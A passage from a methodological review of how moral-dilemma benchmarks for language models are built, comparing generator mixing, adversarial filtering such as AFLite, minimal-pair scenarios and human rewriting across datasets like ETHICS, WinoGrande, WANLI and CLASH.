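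The mix of generators is also uneven. Two of the three come from OpenAI, while the tested models include both GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. If each generator wrote a third of the items and a model gained 6 points on items from its own company, GPT-5 would gain 4 points overall and Claude 4 Sonnet would gain 2. The study measures how far models change their opinions rather than their accuracy, so the bias would take a different form. For example, a model might hold more firmly to its view of a dilemma it had written.

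All three generators received the same prompt, which asked for legal, practical and social constraints. The published dilemma, about an unlicensed street performance, includes a permit backlog, residents losing sleep, worried traders, a nearby bus lane and police under pressure to reduce noise. If the prompt encourages generators to pile up problems like this, adding a fourth generator won't prevent it.

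The other, much larger dataset comes from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). It contains more than 410,000 generated requests that force a model to trade one value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that cloud computing will halve costs, with no caveats. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each wrote about a third of the requests.

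The team used three generators because they differed in style and in the topics they wrote about most often. This is some evidence that mixing generators adds variety, but the reported diversity figures are for the combined set, so we can't tell from them how much less varied an equally large set from one model would have been.

All three generators are also among the twelve tested models. The twelve include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, whose companies' models wrote no scenarios. Claude 4 Opus, one of the generators, also wrote the scales for scoring the responses. A breakdown of the results by generator would show whether these overlaps affected the differences between companies.

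### Do different models write different scenarios?

Mixing generators makes a pattern rarer only if some of them lack it. If one of four generators names 80% of its characters Emma and the others never use the name, 20% of the characters in the pool are named Emma. But if all four use the same stock plot in 80% of their scenarios, 80% of the pooled scenarios still have that plot.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. The team collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests and compared the answers' embeddings. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. The team warns that combining models may therefore not produce real diversity.

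Much of the similarity in those scores comes from the answers having the same topic and format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that two answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas are clearly different. Some convergence remains, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

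Counting how often models repeat the same idea gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. In the original study's data, the figure was 90.2%. Neither study has a comparable set of human answers, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have learned part of this habit from people.

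A metaphor is much shorter than a moral scenario, but models' stories are also more alike than human ones. Models may share preferences as readers too, since models from other companies also favoured GPT-5's alternatives in Choi and colleagues' study. Even a perfectly balanced pool of generators could therefore make scenarios easier for all models than for people, and a check for self-bias would not detect this.

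Changing the prompt may add more variety than adding a generator. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how many independent ways the answers vary. Telling the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés raised the average for a single model from 17.4 to 28.9. Pooling all 15 models without changing the prompt gave 43.7, but the pool had 15 times as many answers, which alone raises the measure. Under the best prompts, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

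Most of the rare metaphors came from answers that listed several options, which only five of the 15 models tended to give. Among answers with a single metaphor, 85% used the river. Likewise, a generator may be able to produce less common plots but rarely do so when asked for one scenario. An easy test would be to ask for ten different plots and develop the less common ones, though no one appears to have compared this with mixing generators for moral scenarios.

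## Does removing items solvable from surface cues work?

Generators from different companies often share habits, so a pooled dataset can still contain cues that give answers away. Adversarial filtering removes drafted items that a weak model, or one shown only part of the item, answers correctly. This reliably makes a test harder for models. It is less certain to make the test better, because filters also remove items that are easy for good reasons and tend to keep items with doubtful labels. Filtering also requires an agreed answer, which many dilemmas don't have. For these, pairs of scenarios that differ in one morally relevant fact look more promising than deletion.

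### How AFLite works

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known filter, AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), and applied it to sentences with a gap and two possible answers. In one, a monkey plays with the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds the ___ exciting. Crowdworkers wrote the sentences in pairs, and the other version of this one replaces "exciting" with "dull", which reverses the answer.

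AFLite has five steps, shown here with the settings for WinoGrande:

1. A language model turns each item into an embedding. The team used RoBERTa, a model from 2019, and first trained it on 6,000 of the items, which they then discarded.
2. The program picks 10,000 items at random, trains a simple classifier to predict their answers from the embeddings, and tests it on all the other items. It does this 64 times with different random picks.
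3. The program gives each item a score, counting only the classifiers that did not train on it:

   score = correct predictions for the item ÷ all predictions for the item

4. It deletes the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on the remaining items until fewer than 500 reach 0.75 or fewer than 10,000 are left.

Here are five invented items from a toy run. Ten classifiers each train on half the items and predict whether Emma acts wrongly, and each round deletes at most two items.

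| Item | Label | Correct predictions | Score | First round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma signs a claim that Mark dishonestly inflated | Wrong | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | Deleted |
| Emma honestly tells Mark that she can't sign for a dinner that never happened | Acceptable | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | Deleted |
| Emma dishonestly claims the same train fare twice | Wrong | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | Kept, limit reached |
| Emma signs for a client dinner on a night when she saw Mark at a concert | Wrong | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | Kept |
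| Emma signs for a dinner that the client cancelled, because the restaurant kept the deposit | Acceptable | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | Kept |

In the second round, the classifiers are trained without the first item, so they may link "dishonestly" less strongly with a wrong act. If they now label the train fare item correctly only three times out of five, its score falls to 0.60 and it stays in the dataset. The item still contains the loaded word, but the word is now a less useful cue.

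Filtering cut WinoGrande from about 47,000 items to 12,282, roughly a quarter of the original set. In some of the deleted items, the sentiment in the first half of the sentence matched the sentiment at the gap, as with "loved" and "exciting". That pattern would be hard to find by counting words. The best model at the time scored 79.1% on the filtered set, compared with 94% for people.

These settings assume a very large dataset. *DailyDilemmas* and MoralChoice each have fewer than 1,400 scenarios, too few for even one training sample of 10,000. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a study of how models order events in time, used a smaller version with 20 classifiers and a cutoff of 0.8. But a team would still need nearly 4,000 labelled drafts to get 1,000 moral scenarios at WinoGrande's yield, and labels from people cost far more than drafts from a model.

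### What the filter removes

Verifying that a filter has removed cues is hard because nobody knows in advance which items contain them. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, solved this problem by planting cues in artificial data. They arranged coloured points in rings, which a linear classifier can't separate, and gave 75% of the points an extra feature that revealed the colour. On the set with the most clearly separated rings, the AFLite filter reduced the linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%. The accuracy of a more flexible classifier, which could learn the rings, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite had therefore removed most of the shortcut and left the real task solvable.

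The result is less clear on real text. The team filtered SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Accuracy on SNLI (%) | Full set | Random cut to the filtered size | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
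| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

The partial-input score fell by more than 20 points, so the filter removed cues. But people's scores also fell by 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete items that are genuinely easy. In one deleted item, anyone who reads both sentences can easily see that "A man smiles" follows from a sentence about a man in a green apron who smiles behind a food stand.

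The filter can't distinguish these cases because it uses only whether a classifier succeeded, not why. The classifiers are simple, but their embeddings come from a language model and may already encode what the text means. With a stronger model, a larger share of the deleted items will be ones solved from meaning rather than surface cues. This matters more now than in 2020, when the embeddings came from much weaker models.

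### Filtered moral data written by people

Researchers have used related methods on at least two moral datasets, both written mostly by people. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, ETHICS, which has more than 130,000 short examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Crowdworkers wrote most of them, and some longer ones come from Reddit. The researchers wanted clear-cut cases, so for most tasks they kept an example only if at least four of five new annotators agreed on its label.

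Their filter was simpler than AFLite. They trained two small models, distilled versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on 80% of the examples and measured their errors on the other 20%. After five rounds with different splits, they put the examples with the largest errors into a Hard Test set and drew the normal Test set from the rest. These are the published scores:

| Model | All five tasks, normal | All five tasks, hard | Everyday morality, normal | Everyday morality, hard |
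|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.2 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-base | 51.6 | 24.0 | 86.5 | 48.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.0 | 44.1 | 90.4 | 63.4 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 71.0 | 47.9 | 85.1 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3 | 39.3 | 32.3 | 73.3 | 66.0 |

The first three trained models lost 23 to 28 points on average, while GPT-3, which saw only a few examples in its prompt, lost 7. On everyday morality, GPT-3 went from last to first. One explanation is that the other models had learned the dataset's cues during training and GPT-3 had not. Another is that the filter selected against them, since two of the three are closely related to the models used for filtering. Either or both could be true, and the scores are not enough to tell.

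BERT-base also scored 44.9% on the hard comparisons of well-being, where guessing gives 50%. A model that relied on surface cues should have scored about 50% if the filter had only removed them, so the lower score suggests that the remaining cues point to the wrong answer or that some labels are wrong. The normal set also went through an extra round of agreement checks, which could account for part of the gap between the normal and hard sets. Hendrycks and colleagues' results table covers only models, so it doesn't show whether people also found the hard set harder.

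These scores are out of date. In *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 96% on a small set of brief everyday dilemmas from ETHICS, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 93%. Scores on other parts of the dataset are still low, though not always because the items are hard. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 scored only 67.4% on 400 ETHICS items. But on the virtue items in that sample, every model scored below the 88.3% it would have got by always giving the most common answer. On *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, GPT-4o scored 94.3% on everyday morality and 44.5% on virtue, where it got credit only if it classified every related example correctly. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and none of the three studies compares the normal and hard sets, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown.

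The second dataset, *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), contains 12,000 short stories written by crowdworkers. Each story has a norm, a situation, an intention, and a moral and an immoral action, each with its consequences. The team told the crowdworkers to avoid charged words such as "steal" and "assaulted" in the actions.

The team changed which stories went into the test set rather than deleting any. The first split tested unfamiliar norms. For the second, the team identified the 100 words most typical of either moral or immoral actions and tested on the stories with the fewest of them. The third tested on the stories whose two actions had the most similar wording. RoBERTa, shown only an action, judged it correctly 84% of the time on the first split, 79% on the second and 80% on the third.

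The drop of four or five points suggests that word cues helped, though less than the ETHICS gap might suggest. The remaining 79% may not all come from cues, because many actions are recognisably wrong without any context. The consequences were a much stronger cue. RoBERTa scored 98% to 99% when its input also included them, because good actions nearly always led to good outcomes. GPT-5 has since reached 98.8% on a sample of Moral Stories.

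### A dilemma has no answer to predict

No published work appears to have used AFLite on machine-written moral scenarios. The teams that generate them have used other checks. For MoralChoice, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* describes a manual review of every scenario and a program that dropped one of any two low-ambiguity scenarios with very similar wording. The reviewers also cut clauses that spelled out an action's consequences, and the results for Moral Stories suggest this was wise.

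*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* comes closer to adversarial filtering. It used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite posts from r/AmItheAsshole without the forum's language, then to judge three times whether each rewrite came from that forum. It kept only the 7.2% of rewrites that the model never attributed to the forum. This filter helps against memorised verdicts because it removes signs of where a text came from. However, a rewrite could pass and still have an answer that is obvious from its wording.

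The main obstacle is that AFLite counts correct predictions, so it needs a right answer for each item. *DailyDilemmas* deliberately started from actions people were likely to disagree about, so it has no such answers. A team could use a substitute label, but the two obvious choices have their own problems.

One possible label is the majority human verdict. Suppose a set of expense-claim scenarios asks whether Emma should tell the manager at once. In one scenario, Mark has invented a supplier and taken $90,000 over two years, and 97 people in 100 would tell the manager. A classifier will probably predict that answer from "invented", "$90,000" and "two years". The filter would then delete the scenario, even though those words are the facts that make the case clear, not artifacts.

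If 55% of people would tell the manager and 45% would first talk to Mark, a majority of five judges will choose "talk to Mark" about 41% of the time by chance. A classifier can't predict a label that is this close to random, so the filter keeps the scenario. A team that filters this way will tend to lose its clear cases and keep labels that another five judges might reverse.

The other substitute is the answer the generator intended. If it was asked to write a scenario in which Emma should refuse to sign, the label is "refuse". This works if the text matches the plan. But if the generator mistakenly adds that the manager approved the payment in writing, the classifiers will predict "sign" while the label is still "refuse". The item will then get a very low score, and the filter will treat it as one of the best in the set. The filter may also delete a plain case in which Emma knows that the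 dinner never happened, because "never happened" predicts the answer. A test without such cases can't detect a model that would approve an obvious fraud.

A partial-input filter avoids some of this. Classifiers given only the options can't use the $90,000 or the invented supplier, so they will mostly catch loaded options such as "Betray the company's trust". But the filter still needs a label and can't find cues in the story.

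### Distorted coverage and unfair rankings

The loss of clear cases is part of a wider objection by Bowman and Dahl (2021) in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*. They argue that a filter can remove whole skills from a test because the filter model has already mastered them. The test then no longer covers the task, and a low score on it is weak evidence of how well a model would do on ordinary cases.

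They also point out that a filtered test keeps the items the filter model got wrong, so it rewards a new model for making different mistakes, even if it makes just as many. Suppose the filter model is too lenient with friends and a new model is too harsh on them. The filter deletes the cases where harshness is wrong, because the lenient model got those right, and the harsh model looks better than it is.

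Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested such effects with 18 models. They filtered the test items of four datasets using AFLite with embeddings from each model in turn, and scored all 18 models on the items that remained each time. Two of the datasets contained sentence pairs like those in SNLI, and two were multiple-choice tests of common sense, one of them about social situations.

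Stronger filter models produced harder tests. On one of the sentence-pair sets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. Nearly every model fell several places when the filter used the same underlying model, and none rose. On the two common-sense tests, which are closer to moral scenarios, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, but the exact order changed with the filter.

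Some of this instability is expected, since a few items can move a model several places if all the scores end up between 35% and 45%. But this doesn't explain the penalty for the filter's own family.

For moral scenarios, the most important finding is that stronger filters kept items on which annotators agreed less. Phang and colleagues found this using sentence pairs labelled by five people each. The pairs deleted in the first round had consistently high agreement. The team couldn't tell whether the surviving pairs were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In a moral dataset, many of the surviving items would probably be contested, and contested items shouldn't be scored against a single answer.

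### HellaSwag and machine-written options

None of this evidence involves machine-written items. The best-studied case with such items is *HellaSwag* (2019), a test of common sense in which a model reads the start of a passage and picks the most plausible of four endings. The correct ending comes from a real text, and an early GPT model wrote the wrong ones. The filter kept the wrong endings that fooled a model, and people then checked the results.

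HellaSwag was built because SWAG, an earlier filtered test, quickly became too easy for models. People scored 88% on SWAG, and the models of the time scored under 60%. Then BERT came out and scored 86%. HellaSwag was harder for models at first, and they scored less than 50% while people scored about 95%.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) later examined all 10,042 of the benchmark's public validation items. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the items, and on a sample its labels matched those of human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels matched each other. It labelled 85.1% of items as having implausible wrong endings and 8.0% as having more than one correct ending. One implausible ending recommends improving a car seat's colour with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

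The team also removed the start of each passage and had models choose among the endings alone. On average, 68% of their choices stayed the same. That figure includes wrong choices that stayed wrong, but accuracy was high too. In one check, Gemma 3 12B scored 79.2% with the start of the passage and 64.6% without it, compared with 25% for random guessing. All ten models in the main comparison answered the same 18% of items correctly from the endings alone.

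The filter had removed endings that a 2019 model could detect, and later models detected the rest. Sakaguchi and colleagues had warned that when only the wrong options are machine-written, a model can learn to recognise machine-written text instead of solving the problem. A moral dataset would have the same weakness if it paired real decisions from forum posts with machine-written alternatives. If one generator writes every option, that cue disappears, though the generator may still write the "right" option differently from the others.

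HellaSwag's generator was far weaker than current ones, so a new dataset should contain much less nonsense. But filtering any dataset still shows only that it is hard for the models used as filters.

### Several filters, and repair instead of deletion

These objections have partial answers. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, so that the penalty doesn't fall entirely on one model family. They note that this would cost much more and that the filter would still favour items with low agreement. The ETHICS team used two filter models, but both were small and closely related to models the team then tested. It would be fairer to choose filter models that won't appear in the ranking.

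The loss of coverage is easier to deal with, because a team can keep the items it filters out. ETHICS has a normal set and a hard set, with separate scores for each. Another moral dataset could do the same and keep the obvious cases of fraud in its normal set.

Editors can also repair an item instead of deleting it. If "dishonestly" gives the answer away, they can remove the word and keep the situation. Bowman and Dahl favour having experts correct artifacts and fill gaps in a crowdsourced set. Repair also avoids a problem with deletion. Chizhov and colleagues found that removing HellaSwag's faulty items would leave little except WikiHow tutorials.

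But repairs have to target the cue itself. PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, has a manually corrected successor whose wrong answers contain language errors less than half as often (15% against 34%). Without seeing the questions, Gemma 3 12B scored 79.7% on the English part of the new version and 77.1% on the old one. The new set has only 100 English items, so the small rise is not meaningful, but there is no sign that cleaner language made the answers harder to guess.

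A team can also put surface cues in the wrong answers to mislead models that rely on them. *MORABLES* (2025), which asks for the moral of a fable, includes wrong answers that match superficial features of the story or only part of its plot. GPT-4o chose the right moral 84.0% of the time. In a scenario about an expense claim, a team could describe the worse option in warmer words. If it did this in every item, however, colder wording would become a new cue to the right answer.

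### Changing one fact instead

Writing items in pairs avoids the need to delete any. A team writes two versions of a scenario that share almost all their text but differ in one morally relevant fact that changes the right answer. A cue in the shared text predicts the same answer for both versions, so it is wrong for one of them. A model that relies only on that cue scores 50% on single items but never gets a whole pair right, while random guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

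Here is the expense claim as a pair, with a third version as a control:

> Mark has claimed $412 for a client dinner on the 14th. Emma saw him at a school concert that evening. When she asks about it, he [...]. He needs her signature by Friday.
>
> (A) Sign the claim.
>
> (B) Send it back unsigned.

| Version | What Mark does when she asks | Defensible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says the dinner was on the 13th, corrects the date and shows her the receipt | Sign |
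| 2 | Says there was no dinner, but the firm never paid him for fixing the van | Send it back |
| 3 | The same as in version 2, but the concert is now a football match | Send it back |

The options are identical, so they can't reveal the answer, and neither can Emma's name, the deadline or the concert. In the same test on WinoGrande, Gemma 3 12B scored 49.8% without the sentence, which is about chance for two answers. Chizhov and colleagues attribute this to the answers being single words, which leave little room for cues.

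The third version shows whether a model is reacting to the moral fact or to any change at all. The trivial edits by van Nuenen and Sachdeva are a good template, since each was meant to alter at most 10% of the text. If a model's answer changes as often between versions 2 and 3 as between 1 and 2, getting the pair right is weak evidence that the model is responding to the moral fact.

ETHICS already uses this idea. In one pair, a customer who gets too much change either "knowingly left" or "instantly returned it". In another group, expecting a partner to pay for dinner is reasonable on an anniversary but not after cheating on them. The justice items are scored in groups of four, and a model gets credit only if it classifies all four correctly, which would happen about 6% of the time by guessing.

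Pairs don't remove every cue, because the changed words can contain one. "Knowingly left" sounds guilty even without the story. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs such as lying "to save innocent lives" and lying "to save your public face", where a model could react to the word "innocent". In Moral Stories, RoBERTa could still judge 80% of actions correctly from the action alone in the split with the most similar wording. In the expense claim, "receipt" would become a cue if every innocent version in the dataset mentioned one. A partial-input test on the changed phrase alone would reveal such patterns.

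Filtering also conflicts with pairing, because AFLite scores each item separately and can delete one twin while keeping the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the filtered WinoGrande questions had lost their twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports slightly more than half. A team that wants both should score and delete whole pairs, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their groups.

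Pairs are also useful for contested items because they don't need a right answer. Suppose Emma must decide whether to go to the manager at once or give Mark a day to withdraw a false claim. In one version this is his first false claim, and in the other she has already caught him once. People may disagree about both versions, but more will probably choose the manager in the second. If human judgments confirm that shift, a model should shift in the same direction, whichever option it prefers overall.

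*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers two measures that would suit this. The study adds emotions to groups of ETHICS justice items and checks whether the gap between a model's ratings of reasonable and unreasonable claims shrinks (contrast collapse) or reverses (contrast flip). In the expense claim scenario, the model would show a collapse if Mark's history affected its judgment less than people's, and a flip if it became more lenient after a second offence. Both measures require human judgments on each version, which roughly doubles the cost of labelling, and neither addresses a stock plot that both versions share.

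## What does human rewriting add?

A person who rewrites a draft can replace a stock plot, which filters and paired versions leave in place. Researchers rarely ask for that much rewriting. When they call a dataset human-verified or human-refined, they usually mean that people approved drafts, corrected sentences or added details to a model's story. No published study appears to have measured how much any of this human work improves a moral test.

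### Four kinds of human work

A person can approve or reject a draft, correct its language, rewrite its substance, or ignore it and write a new scenario. Here is what each could do with the bare-prompt scenario about Emma and Mark:

| Human work | Result |
|---|---|
| Approve or reject | The scenario stays as it is, with "dishonestly" and "betray", or it disappears |
| Correct the language | Emma, an accountant, finds that her colleague and friend Mark has claimed $400 that he did not spend. Should she (A) report the claim to their manager or (B) help him hide it? |
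| Rewrite the substance | Mark has claimed $412 for a dinner that never took place. He says the firm still owes him for fixing the van. Emma can sign the claim, hand it back to him or show it to their manager. |
| Write from scratch | Emma signed Mark's claims for a year without reading them. An auditor now asks whether she checked the receipts. If she says no, she and Mark may both lose their jobs. |

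Rejecting a draft helps only if the same generator can produce a better one. The benefit also depends on what the reviewer looks for. Language researchers, for example, often preferred machine-written reading questions that turned out to be easier for models. Correcting the language removes the loaded words but keeps the plot, in which a conscientious employee discovers a friend's wrongdoing. The substantive rewrite adds Mark's excuse and a third option, but Emma is still the innocent party. Only the scenario written from scratch has a different plot.

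The best account of what skilled editors change comes from a study of fiction and essays, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), in which 18 professional writers edited 1,057 machine-written paragraphs. They made 8,035 edits, seven to eight per paragraph, and sorted them by the fault each one corrected: clichés, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording or inconsistent tense. Clichés and purple prose appeared even though the prompt had told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Expert readers later tended to prefer the writers' edits to a model's edits, and a model's edits to the original paragraphs.

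Most of these faults are in the language, but an editor can't fix a lack of detail without inventing facts. In one example, a paragraph describes the noise of a restaurant where a father and daughter eat. The edited version explains that they have had dinner there for two years, since her mother died. That improves a story, but a similar addition to a moral scenario could change the answer. If Mark's wife has just died, more people may want Emma to speak to him privately first.

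### WANLI: many approvals, few revisions

The precedent for having people revise machine drafts comes from outside moral testing. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of sentence pairs, built mainly for training. As in SNLI, each label says whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The team wanted to replace the usual method of having crowdworkers write every example, because people who write many examples quickly fall back on a few patterns.

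The pipeline had four stages:

1. **Seeds.** The team trained a model on MultiNLI, a crowdsourced set of 393,000 pairs. They took the quarter of the pairs on which the model's confidence in the right answer varied most during training, about 98,000 in all.
2. **Drafts.** GPT-3 saw each seed with four similar pairs and wrote up to five new ones. This produced 372,404 drafts in the right format.
3. **Filter.** A program removed obvious failures, such as pairs of identical sentences, and 287,241 drafts remained. It then kept the half on which the model's predictions had varied most.
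4. **Review.** Two crowdworkers labelled each of 118,724 drafts, and either of them could revise or discard it.

The team kept 107,885 examples, or 91% of those reviewed. Only 3.5% of these, about 3,800, contained a revision. Most revisions were small, and about three quarters left the sentence between one word shorter and two words longer. They typically removed a redundancy or clarified whom a pronoun referred to.

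Revisions were rare partly because the team restricted them. In pilots, workers who revised freely often simplified the examples and brought back artifacts known from human-written datasets. The team therefore asked for minimal changes and accepted a revision only if both workers had revised the example. Editors of moral scenarios could cause the same problem. If they clarify every unclear case by adding that Emma "knows it is wrong", that phrase becomes a surface cue.

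Liu and colleagues trained the same model separately on the resulting dataset, WANLI, and on MultiNLI, which is about four times larger, then compared the two versions on eight outside test sets. The WANLI version did better on all eight. It scored 89.3%, against 78.1% for the MultiNLI version, on HANS, which tests whether models rely on overlapping words, and 41.1% against 32.4% on a set that people had written to fool models. On MultiNLI's own test items, however, the WANLI version scored about 80%, against about 90% for the MultiNLI version.

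WANLI also had a weaker form of a familiar artifact, in which the second sentence alone helps to predict the label. A simple classifier that saw only that sentence scored 41.6%, against 49.6% for an equally large part of MultiNLI and about 33% for guessing. But WANLI had new patterns too, as words such as "second" and "was" helped to predict the label, and 46% of the places mentioned were in the United States, compared with 26% in MultiNLI.

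Revisions can't explain much of the improvement, because they affected so few examples. The workers' labels probably mattered more. The filter had kept equal numbers of drafts intended for each of the three answers, yet only 15% of the final examples were labelled as contradictions. GPT-3 had often failed to write the intended contradiction, and the workers caught this. Liu and colleagues could not afford to rebuild the dataset with one step left out at a time, so nobody knows how much each step contributed. Current generators make fewer such mistakes, but the result suggests checking whether a scenario still supports its intended answer may be more valuable than polishing its sentences.

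### D2VBench: adding reasons to do the wrong thing

Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) ask more of their annotators in *D2VBench*, a benchmark of 10,000 everyday value dilemmas in Chinese. The dilemmas are based on 158 value concepts, such as environmental safety. For each concept, a model proposes situations and roles, writes a first-person dilemma for each role, and drafts four possible actions.

Two annotators then judge whether each dilemma is clear and close to daily life, and value experts settle any disagreement. Pairs of annotators check the four actions in the same way. One annotator then adds plausible reasons for acting against what the team calls universal values and spells out the severe consequences of doing so.

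The published example is about a pesticide dealer in North China. In the draft, the family shop depends on highly toxic products that are polluting the rivers. The dealer wants to promote biological pest control, but farmers find it slow and expensive, and relatives and competitors have doubts. In the refined version, which is about twice as long in English translation, the government will ban the products within three months, the dealer's father calls the change a betrayal of family tradition, and competitors threaten a boycott that could lead to bankruptcy.

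The new version gives the dealer stronger reasons to resist change, but it is not clearly harder. Hao and colleagues say that the ban turns a voluntary choice into an obligation. A dealer who will lose their business licence for selling the old products has less to decide than one who may keep selling them.

The refined version also seems no less formulaic than the draft. Its deadline, family conflict and threat to the dealer's livelihood resemble the complications that a prompt added to scenarios in *MoReBench*, and its closing question lists the pressures again. In another item, a property company's lawyer faces broken cameras, injured residents, corrupt regulators, a closed whistleblowing channel and danger to the lawyer's family. A few examples can't show how common such formulaic scenarios are, but they show that scenarios can remain formulaic despite human involvement.

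To score a model, the team lets it answer freely. Two judge models match the answer to one or more of the four actions and count how many of the prepared points it covers, such as risks, responsibilities and practical obstacles. Each action has about 13 points, and the action closest to universal values has 1.5 times the weight of the others. These are the averages over the three main categories of values, on a scale from 0 to 100:

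| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 60.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 59.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 57.4 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 55.5 |

All eight models date from 2025 and were scored only on the finished items. Hao and colleagues tested other choices, such as how to match answers to actions and how much weight to give the preferred one, but did not run the unrefined dilemmas for comparison. That comparison would still need care because added reasons give a model more to mention, as with the extended scenarios in *MoReBench*.

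The human check also missed some possible actions. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 1.5% of answers matched none of the four options. In a sample of 100 such answers, 62 involved going to formal channels such as the police or the courts. Hao and colleagues see this as avoiding the dilemma, and it may be, but it is also what many people would do. An annotator who checks whether four listed actions are reasonable may not notice that a fifth is missing.

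### MORABLES: reviewers who have to answer

A reviewer who knows the intended answer can easily see why it is right. *MORABLES* avoids this problem by having reviewers answer the items themselves. Each of its 709 fables comes with the original moral and four wrong ones, two of which GPT-4o wrote. Five native English speakers with graduate-level education shared the work, and two answered each fable independently. They could choose several morals if these seemed equally good. If both gave a wrong answer, the team examined the fable.

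In 152 fables (21%), at least one moral or wrong option needed replacing. This is good evidence that careful human validation finds faults, even in a dataset whose stories and correct answers come from published books. The effect of the repairs on scores is unknown, because the published accuracies are all for the finished set. Replacing a wrong option that was as good as the right one makes an item more valid, but probably also easier.

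The team wrote a replacement option by hand only when a model could not produce a suitable one. A team can therefore report thorough human validation even when a model generated most of the new text.

Human reviewers can also approve items with strong surface cues. In an early version of the task, models chose between the true moral and an opposite one written by GPT-4o. The opposites were coherent and clearly wrong, so a reviewer would have had little reason to reject them. Yet five models picked the true moral about 90% to 94% of the time without seeing the fable, presumably because it was more sensible advice. The team left this version out of the benchmark. A partial-input test, such as this one without the fable, is still necessary after people have approved every item.

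### CLASH: human cases, machine-drafted questions

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) starts with 345 high-stakes dilemmas that people wrote, collected from five websites with cases in medicine, business, journalism and government. In one, a bank teller has mistakenly paid a customer $900 too much and will lose her job if her manager reports the loss.

GPT-4o did much of the remaining writing. It extracted a disputed action from each case, such as debiting the customer's account, and named one reason for it and one against. It then described eleven versions of "Character A", who hold these values to different degrees or change their minds. People checked all of this material against detailed lists of criteria. For the reasons and the characters, they could copy a draft unchanged if it met the criteria.

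The tested model must predict whether Character A would find the action acceptable, with "ambiguous" as a possible answer. Even a contested dilemma can then have a defensible reference answer, because the question is about the character's values rather than what is right. Annotators who did not know the intended answers agreed almost perfectly (average kappa of 0.985).

When the character valued both sides equally, the correct answer was "ambiguous". GPT-5 scored 24.1% on these questions and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.0%. The best of the 14 models, a version of Mistral, scored 62.9%. When the character leaned towards one side, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored about 95%. Across all question types, two people scored 92.8% on 50 of the situations, while GPT-5 scored 86.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 88.9% on the full set.

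The answer depends mainly on the character description, which GPT-4o drafted, and on how readily the model answers "ambiguous", so it would be a mistake to credit the low scores to the human-written cases. The choice of sources matters too, because Lee and colleagues tried ten cases from various websites and selected sites where GPT-4o scored below 60% on at least one type of character. No person had checked the descriptions in that trial, so some of the low scores may have come from faulty drafts.

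### The few before-and-after comparisons

Lee and colleagues report one relevant comparison, in which they tested six open-weight models on the original cases and on GPT-4o summaries of them. Accuracy on the originals was 0.65 points higher for questions about whether the action was acceptable and 1.25 points higher for questions about whether the character would feel uncomfortable. It was 0.69 points lower for questions about characters whose values might change.

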